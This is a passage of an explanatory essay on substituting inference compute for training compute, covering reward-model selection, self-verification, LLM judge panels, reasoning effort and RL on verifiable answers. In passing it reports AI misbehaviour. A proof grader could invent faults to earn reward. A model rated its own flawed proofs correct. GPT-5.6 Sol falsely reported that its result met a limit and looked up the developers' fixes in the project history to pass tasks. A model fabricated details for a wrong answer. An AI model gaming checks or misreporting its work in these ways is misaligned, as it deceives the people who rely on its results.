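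AlphaProof's search can abandon a promising route in the same way, but Lean checks the finished proof, so a bad estimate never leads the system to submit an incorrect proof.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling before quality falls. In the example where quality peaks at 100 answers, stopping there instead of at 10,000 avoids losing a quarter of the gain and uses a hundredth of the compute. The peak is hard to locate because it varies between prompts and the true quality is unknown. Yano and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores of the answers so far, assumes that the curve with the higher average represents right answers, calculates $n^*$ and stops if more sampling looks harmful. That assumption fails on questions where the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, which are also the questions where selection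 does the most harm.

Another approach is to trust extreme scores less. Huang and colleagues' method sets a baseline score for each prompt and accepts an answer with a probability that grows with how far its score exceeds the baseline. A rare answer with a very high score is still more likely to be chosen than any other single answer, but it is not guaranteed to be. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with taking a single answer, for the small model Phi-3-Mini with up to 8,192 answers per problem.

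| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Using a better reward model helped far more than using a bad one more cautiously. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n produced worse answers than no selection, and caution prevented this but gained little. With the two strongest, caution made little difference. Many of the differences across the paper's tests were not statistically significant, and the researchers used the best setting of the caution parameter for each case, which favours their method.

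Soft selection, a simpler version of the same idea, picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates, moderate randomness gave better outcomes than always taking the top score, but no single setting was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a newer method, Best-of-Tails, that adjusts how cautiously it selects based on the shape of the upper tail of the scores.

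Randomness also helped the search that Yu, Li and Wang studied. When the search picked partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, a selection step kept a valid path more often, by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 12 on unfamiliar problems. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result gave smaller gains, up to 6 points, and worked best when the system ignored the partial solution's own score. These figures are for single selection steps, so they don't show how many more problems the search would solve.

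Combining several weak verifiers produced larger improvements. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 reward models and LLM judges, whose success at picking right answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. A plain average gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best. With plenty of labelled answers, the researchers could instead weight the verifiers by accuracy, which beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points.

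The Weaver system estimates how much weight to give each verifier from how often the verifiers agree, which takes very few labels. If two verifiers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of answers. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree on only 52%. Comparing many pairs reveals which verifiers are accurate. Weaver also needs an estimate of how many answers are right overall, which it gets from labels for about 1% of the questions.

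With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, an improvement of 14.5% over the model's first answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.7%, and the older GPT-4o scored 69.0%. Repeated sampling with many weak verifiers thus matched a model that had extensive further training. The result doesn't show exactly how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute, because developers also had to train the 33 verifiers.

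Running so many verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by up to 99.97%. However, Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models are easier to over-optimise, so the small model may do worse when it chooses among many thousands of answers.

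Weaver's estimates also depend on the verifiers making different mistakes. Reward models tend to share some biases, such as giving long answers higher scores. If most of them overrate the same wrong answer, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and adding more verifiers of the same kind doesn't help.

New labels can correct a shared bias, especially labels for the answers that currently score highest. In Reddy and Karmakar's program-writing experiments, checking the top-scoring candidates and retraining the scorer on the results took about a tenth as many labels as checking random candidates. They could get those labels by running the programs, but a person has to label each essay or research proposal.

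## Models that judge their own answers

A language model can grade an essay or a research proposal without new labels when prompted to look for errors and give a score. In self-verification, the model that wrote the candidate answers also judges them. If this worked as well as a proof checker, inference compute could replace training compute on almost any task, because one model would supply both the candidates and the verifier.

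Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, made a strong early case for having models judge their own answers. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting proofs, looked for errors and judged the answer right or wrong. An answer's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top three scores were almost equal and the answers disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

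| Method | AIME 2024 (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Gemini, majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Gemini, self-verification of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Self-verification beat voting on all four tests and brought Gemini slightly above o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On one question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, only one of the 200 answers was right, and 124 were the same wrong number. Self-verification gave the right answer a score of 98%, the next best answer 76% and the most common answer 36%.

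Among questions where at least one candidate was right, the judge's accuracy rose with the number of candidates, even though more candidates give it more chances to mistake a wrong answer for a right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a right answer with clear, rigorous reasoning, which is easier to recognise.

The judge still missed many right answers. On spatial puzzles, at least one of the 200 answers was right for 95.6% of the questions, but the system submitted a right one for only 46.7%. The full procedure also used about 130 million tokens per AIME question, which cost $650. Writing the 200 answers took at most 1.6 million of those tokens, so almost 99% of the compute went to checking them. Dropping weak answers after ten checks would cut the cost to about $200.

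### Grading proofs in ordinary language

AIME answers are numbers, but much of mathematics consists of proofs, and few are written in Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score, and it received a higher reward the closer that score was to the mathematician's.

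The grader could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's judgment to the reward raised its average quality rating of the fault reports from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

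The researchers then used the grader to train a model to write proofs. At first, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws in them. The researchers therefore based about a quarter of its reward on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so that reporting a flaw earned more reward than denying it.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find. For the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human labels with repeated checks. The grader examined each proof many times, the meta-verifier reviewed any faults the grader reported, and a proof got full marks only if none of those faults were confirmed. This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

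On the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. For each of the 64 best proofs, it then took eight of the fault reports and wrote a revised proof in response to each one. The process stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. According to human experts, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

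Requiring an answer to pass 64 checks is a strict test if a flaw is merely easy to overlook. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model consistently mistakes a false step for a valid one, more checks won't help.

### Random and consistent errors

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They considered every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. Let $p$ be the chance that the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one. The ranking error is the average of $p$ over all pairs, and each pair's share splits into two parts:

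$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Suppose one judge has a 30% chance of misranking a pair each time it compares them, while another always misranks the same 30% of pairs and ranks the rest correctly. Both have a ranking error of 30%, but the first judge's error is 9 points of bias and 21 of variance, while the second's is all bias. If the first judge compares each pair nine times and takes the majority result, its error falls to 10%, and with 25 comparisons it falls to about 2%. Repeating the comparisons doesn't reduce the second judge's error, because it makes the same mistakes each time.

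Some of the first judge's measured bias also disappears with repetition, because a measurement from only a few checks includes some chance errors. The remaining bias comes from pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher on average, and more checks make the judge more likely to misrank those pairs.

Buvanesh and colleagues had two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 answers to each problem in a set covering mathematics, programming and puzzles, then score their own answers. The researchers' method, SCORPIO, sorts the answers into random groups of four, has the model score each group together, and repeats this with new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 percentage points.

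Even so, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Going from 10 to 20 rounds of scoring cut the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers estimate that this share would rise to between 91% and 99% with unlimited rounds. That estimate depends on extending a fitted curve, but even going by the measured shares, more rounds could remove less than half of the error.

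One competition problem was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B found it in 45 of 128 attempts but answered 576 in 67, where the faulty reasoning began by assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the model scored one of these wrong answers alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When it scored the same answer alongside three others, it gave 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one such group, the model compared the final answers, noted that they disagreed and found the false assumption.

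*V1* (2026) likewise found that comparing answers in pairs is more reliable than scoring them separately. But comparison helps most when a wrong answer can be compared with a right one. If 128 answers are split randomly into groups of four and 45 of them are right, a wrong answer has about a 73% chance of being grouped with at least one right answer. If only one of the 128 is right, the chance is about 2%. Comparison therefore probably helps least on problems the generator rarely solves.

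Poor judgement does more damage when a model builds on its own answers. In recursive self-aggregation, the model repeatedly combines several earlier answers into new ones. With GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems, increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 used about 16 times as much compute and lowered accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the share of answers that tried to use unavailable software tools grew from 5.8% at the start to 40% by the last round. When SCORPIO used an imperfect judge to score the answers and discarded the lower-scoring half of the pool after each round, such answers almost vanished and larger pools helped again.

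The gap between one attempt and several is also large for the strongest models. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks in a computer's command line. On its fourth version, making five attempts instead of one would raise GPT-6 Astra's score by 13.0 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9, if the system always recognised a successful attempt. When Gemini 3.1 Pro used SCORPIO to choose among eight of its own attempts on an earlier version, accuracy levelled off 9 points below coverage. As with the small models, the variance kept falling but the bias did not.

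A model judge usually reports only its most likely score, so answers of different quality often tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results by averaging the scores on a 20-point scale, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. They used this method to choose among agents' attempts and reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, the best result at the time. When the judge had to tell a successful attempt from a failed one, using 16 evaluations instead of one raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%.

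### When more judges make things worse

A different model may detect errors that the first one misses. Buvanesh and colleagues found that having GPT-OSS-20B judge Qwen3.5-4B's answers, instead of Qwen judging its own, raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. But GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, so some of this gain comes from its training compute.

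Like reward models, the judges on a panel often make the same mistakes as each other. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers that a Llama model gave to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark. In a third of cases, at least six of eight LLM judges marked the wrong answer correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges such a panel is worth. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\varphi$, the panel is worth

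$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a smaller correlation of 0.21 on other tasks,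 which made ten judges as informative as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

A panel can even do worse than one judge picked at random. Let $T_k$ be the chance that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a right answer, and $F_k$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. As with unit tests, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $T_k/F_k$. Iyengar therefore shows that the panel lowers the accuracy ceiling, compared with one judge, exactly when

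$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. Every judge accepts the same 90% of the right answers and rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any one of them. For the other 40%, that chance is 5%.

| Judges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
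| 1 | 90% | 47% | 56% |
| 3 | 90% | 51% | 54% |
| 9 | 90% | 57% | 51% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 60% | 50% |

The panel rejects nearly all the implausible wrong answers, but as it grows, it accepts the plausible ones more reliably. If judges are unsure about right answers, and each judge accepts any given one 60% of the time, a very large panel accepts all the right answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

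Iyengar found both patterns in real data. On MATH-500, a majority of nine judges lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, and overall accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the panel accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The panel added 1.2 points of accuracy with four candidate answers and 4.8 with 64.

### Splitting the budget between solving and checking

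A written check can be as long as the answer it examines, or longer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the total compute for $S$ answers with $V$ checks each as

$$C = S(1+\lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to an answer. In their experiments, $\lambda$ was 1 or 2. With $\lambda = 2$ and 32 checks per answer, writing and checking just two answers takes as much compute as writing 128 answers and taking a vote.

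Checking beat voting when both methods used the same number of answers, but voting looked much better at equal compute. The table shows how much compute checking needed, as a multiple of the compute voting needed to reach its best result.

| Model and test | To match voting | To beat voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
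| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Checking eventually beats voting because voting stops improving, at around 128 answers for the small Llama model on MATH. Checking helps most on hard problems, where the right answer is often not the most common one. The quality of the judge also matters a lot. Training the small Llama model to check answers reduced the compute it needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16, so here a little training compute replaced a lot of inference compute.

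For the small Llama model on MATH, the best number of answers grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per answer as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many answers and about 2.5 times as many checks per answer. This rule doesn't hold everywhere. In Iyengar's comparison, one check per answer scored within 0.1 points of the best split on MATH-500 but 2.6 points below it on GPQA. Nine checks per answer did worse than one on both tests.

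These comparisons come from questions with short answers. Voting is hard to apply to proofs and essays, so a judge is useful for them if it does better than picking an answer at random.

### Practice problems instead of a verifier

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses inference compute to train a model on practice problems before it attempts the target problem, and avoids judging answers to the target itself. One copy of the model writes programming exercises related to the target, each with a reference program that produces the expected outputs for its tests. A second copy learns to solve the exercises. The first copy's reward is highest for exercises that the second solves about half the time.

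One target problem was to find the largest common divisor of a group of $K$ numbers from a list, where the group had to include a given number. The exercises included counting how many numbers in the list each divisor divides, and finding the largest number that divides at least $K$ of them. Together, these steps nearly solve the target problem.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it sometimes solved, but less than 70% of the time. With no verifier for the target problem, practice raised the share of correct programs among eight submissions by 35 percentage points. Majority voting, which grouped programs by their outputs, did slightly better than practice when the largest group was correct. When an incorrect group was larger, voting did much worse, but practice still helped.

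Practice gained almost nothing on problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, and with strong tests for the target problem, ordinary sampling was slightly better than practice. Self-play can make a model more consistent at things it can already sometimes do, but it doesn't replace a verifier that can pick out one right answer among a thousand. It also needs a reliable way to check the exercises, such as running the code for programming or using Lean for the problem variants that AlphaProof practises on.

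## Reasoning models, which use the verifier during training

Reasoning models get much better at mathematics when they reason for longer, although nothing outside the model checks the answer. This seems to contradict the idea that trading training compute for inference compute depends on a verifier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, each with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. A higher setting makes the chain of reasoning longer on average. With one answer per problem and no tools, the larger model solved 50.4% of the problems in the 2025 AIME competition at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

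These models do depend on a verifier, but their developers used it earlier, during training.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

To train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, developers collect problems with known answers or tests. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the chains whose answers pass more likely and the rest less likely.

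The reward depends only on the final answer, so the developers don't have to specify how the model should reason. But some habits, such as putting a result back into the original equation or giving up on an approach that has led to a contradiction, lead to right answers more often than others. Suppose a model makes an error in 30% of its chains, and rereading fixes half of these errors. Chains without rereading then succeed 70% of the time and chains with it 85%, so training makes rereading more common.

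In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning steps of Qwen and DeepSeek models and look for these habits. On MATH-500 problems, checking answers and backtracking helped the models a lot in reaching the right answer.

The model keeps these habits when it works on new problems, so the developer needs an answer key only for the training problems. The developer does this checking only during training, no matter how many people later use the model.

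### Rewards compared with imitation

A developer could try to do without a verifier by training the model to imitate good chains of reasoning. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) mathematically compares learning from $n$ correct solutions by an expert with learning from $n$ of the model's own attempts, each marked by a verifier. A solution can be up to $H$ tokens long, and the model scores a point for every token left when it reaches the right answer, so reaching it sooner scores higher.

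In the worst case, imitation falls short of a good expert by an amount proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the token budget and $n$ is the number of examples. A simple method that uses the verifier falls short by an amount at most proportional to $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the first shortfall grows as $\sqrt{H}$ while the second stays constant. With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constant factors.

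Imitation does worse than training with rewards because correct solutions to the same problem vary a lot. Some reach the answer directly, and others try several wrong approaches first. A model that imitates both kinds has to learn the wrong approaches too, while rewards favour the attempts that finish sooner.

The result requires that the original model already writes varied correct solutions, and that it has a reasonable chance of doing better than its own average on a problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Setlur and colleagues found that common models met both conditions. In experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of using a verifier grew with the token budget. They also found that best-of-n sampling beat S1, a model trained by imitation. However, best-of-n uses a verifier to choose the answer, so this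 comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using one in training.

Developers still train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. The larger models were often trained with a verifier, so the small ones benefit from it indirectly.

### The exchange rate for longer reasoning

Ruiloba Portilla used published test results to work out how many tokens models with different amounts of training needed to score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The analysis groups models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote, then averages the ten best scores in each group. For a tenfold difference in training compute, the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

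The exchange rate is probably lower when measured in compute rather than tokens, because each token from a smaller model takes less compute. By a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens with it would then take about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Real models don't always follow this rule. GPT-OSS-120B took about nine times as much training compute as GPT-OSS-20B, but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that ratio, 14 times as many tokens would take about ten times as much compute.

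Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models released in every half-year examined, although newer models mostly kept improving up to higher token counts. The data are limited because they compare different models, some newer and better designed than others, and use outside estimates of training compute for most closed models. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, and most of its tests have checkable answers.

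The two GPT-OSS models give a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together and trained them with similar methods. The table shows their scores without tools, except on SWE-bench Verified, where the models edit real software.

| Test | 20B, low effort | 20B, high effort | 120B, low effort | 120B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
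| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

In mathematics and software, the smaller model at high effort nearly matches the larger one at high effort. In health advice, the smaller model at high effort scores 10.5 points below the larger one at low effort, so longer thinking doesn't make up for the ninefold difference in training compute. This may be partly because a smaller model stores fewer facts, which would also explain its results on MMLU. Longer thinking can still improve health advice, though. It raised the larger model's score from 22.8 to 30.0 on a set of especially hard conversations.

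### Higher effort in long tasks

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each task was run only once per setting, and repeated runs on another test suggested that chance alone would produce about as many reversals. The increase in cost was clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the average cost of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting rose from $0.27 at the lowest effort to $1.24 at the highest.

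Much of the extra work went into checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. In one genetics task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at low effort. At its highest effort, it reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's own check showed that it did not.

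Higher effort can also improve scores in ways that wouldn't help with new problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, the project history sometimes contained the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Sun and colleagues started at the lowest effort and raised it only when a check showed that the answer was wrong. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and cost less for most of the closed models. If the check is accurate, it should solve at least as many tasks, because the highest effort is still available as a last resort. The saving comes from stopping early on easy tasks, which again requires a verifier at inference time.

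### Recalling facts

An answer key for training isn't always enough. For example, a developer can easily check a factual answer, such as a person's date of birth, against a reference, but a model without access to one can't derive the date or test it by reasoning.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions that require factual knowledge, without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. Some models gave more wrong answers at higher effort. GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

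In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked when a researcher received an honour. At low effort, it gave up. At high effort, it guessed "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details and became fairly confident in the wrong year.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the limit with information theory. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, $M$ the trained model and $R$ everything it writes in response. If the model can't look anything up, then

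$$I(A;R) \le I(A;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one thing carries about another. Reasoning can't add a fact that the model never learned. Mathematics is different because the answer follows from the question, so more computation can find it.

A model may still have stored a fact that it can't produce straight away, and some reasoning helps in such cases. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on questions about a single fact. Reasoning raised coverage for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases.

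To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, probably because the model can do useful calculations while it processes the extra tokens. The benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Real reasoning helped more, because recalling related facts made the answer easier to find. When those facts were false, the answer was also more likely to be false.

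These results are consistent with the flat accuracy curves, because most of the benefit comes from thinking at all, and thinking longer adds little. Thinking helps most with recalling rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that it improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3.

Training on mathematics and code doesn't seem to teach models the best way to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of questions. The same instruction lowered three models' accuracy in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions with known answers improved recall further.

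### Writing, ideas and forecasts

Longer thinking has helped much less with writing. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-30B with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score on AIME 2025 from 24.6 to 73.9, but on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, only from 78.2 to 79.1. The higher starting point on WritingBench doesn't explain the difference, because MATH-500 started even higher and reasoning still raised its score from 88.2 to 97.5. That is 79% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 4% on WritingBench.

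When writing, the models mostly divided the task into parts and made a plan, but rarely checked or revised a draft. The habits that helped in mathematics therefore didn't carry over automatically, even though a draft can contain errors that a model could find, such as repetition or a missed instruction.

Extended reasoning helped more with producing scientific ideas. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 18 without it and between 31 and 35 with it. The ideas had to meet set constraints, so the model could discard incoherent or repetitive ones before it answered. Each further increase in reasoning length helped less.

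A forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day and had AI agents predict 330 events. GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its effort rose to the second-highest of five settings, but did not improve further at the highest.

Some of that gain probably came from new evidence, because GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls at the second-highest setting than at lower ones. In a separate test at the highest effort, the model predicted each event one day in advance. It was right 31.2% of the time when it could run its own series of searches, about twice as often as when it saw only the results of a single search. Searching can add information the model doesn't have, so the limit for recalling facts doesn't apply.

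A good procedure can also replace some of the reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model's forecasts became much worse at low effort when it just searched and thought, but stayed fairly stable when it followed a set method for breaking each question into parts.

### Checked answers as training data

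Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data by saving the answers that pass a check. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord describes how a lab could have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass, and train the next model on them. The new model then needs fewer attempts on similar problems, and the lab can repeat the process with this better model.

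AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned in this way, much like the Hex players Jones trained. After 25,000 games of self-play, developers trained its network to predict each game's winner and the moves the search had favoured. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger. The rules of Go determined the winner, so the training data could not record the wrong one.

Suppose a model needs 1,000 attempts to solve a typical problem, and a developer uses 10 million attempts to collect 10,000 verified solutions. If training on them reduces the number of attempts to 10, each later problem takes 990 fewer attempts. Not counting the compute for the training itself, the savings exceed the original 10 million attempts after about 10,100 new problems, which a popular model may receive in minutes. But the new problems have to be similar enough to the original ones for the training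 to help.

A weak verifier would let wrong answers into the training data. As with unit tests, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is highest for hard problems, where the model has the most to learn.

For essays, Ord suggests writing many drafts, editing them several times and keeping those that seem most original and free of errors. Liu and colleagues did something similar with a model as the judge. The judge scored and criticised a writer model's draft, and the writer turned the criticism into its own reflections and revised the draft. Liu and colleagues kept only revisions that improved the score. Training on the resulting reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8, close to GPT-5's 85.9. Since WritingBench also uses a model to score the writing, part of this gain may reflect preferences the two judges share.

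Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions favour producing training data this way, because companies are building smaller models relative to their training compute and inference prices are falling quickly. But public data don't show how much companies rely on this method.

### How long the cost of inference lasts

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argues that reasoning models get their results largely by thinking for longer, which users have to pay for each time. In an example from the first generation of these models, reinforcement learning improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from letting the model make use of reasoning about 30 times longer. The extra training added perhaps 1% to the cost of building the model, while the longer reasoning multiplied the cost of each use by 30.

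Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models to estimate the returns from increasing compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from inference would take about a 10,000-fold increase. Large increases were feasible early on because reinforcement learning used very little compute. Once it uses as much as the rest of training, a further tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord therefore expected most later gains to come from more inference compute.

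Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost is real but temporary. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which matches the range in *The Price of Progress* (2025). At that rate, a thirtyfold cost increase disappears in one and a half to two years.

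Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better training methods can greatly improve the returns from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, extra inference compute is often the more efficient choice. But reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

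Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. Someone who needs a fixed ability, such as sorting insurance claims, can wait for the price to fall, but a customer who always wants the best available model keeps paying for long reasoning, because the hardest tasks change as models improve. Epoch AI adds that the measured price decline may overstate the real one, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

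Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a separate objection. A task that takes a person ten hours costs an AI system more than a task that takes one hour. If both cost the same fraction of a human's wages for the work, the system is just as economical on the longer task, even though that task costs ten times as much. By this standard, inference has become less economical only if the cost of AI has risen relative to the cost of human labour for the same work.

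In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He adds that even as prices fall, reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that developers can check and care enough about to train extensively. He therefore thinks benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to how well models do at everything else.

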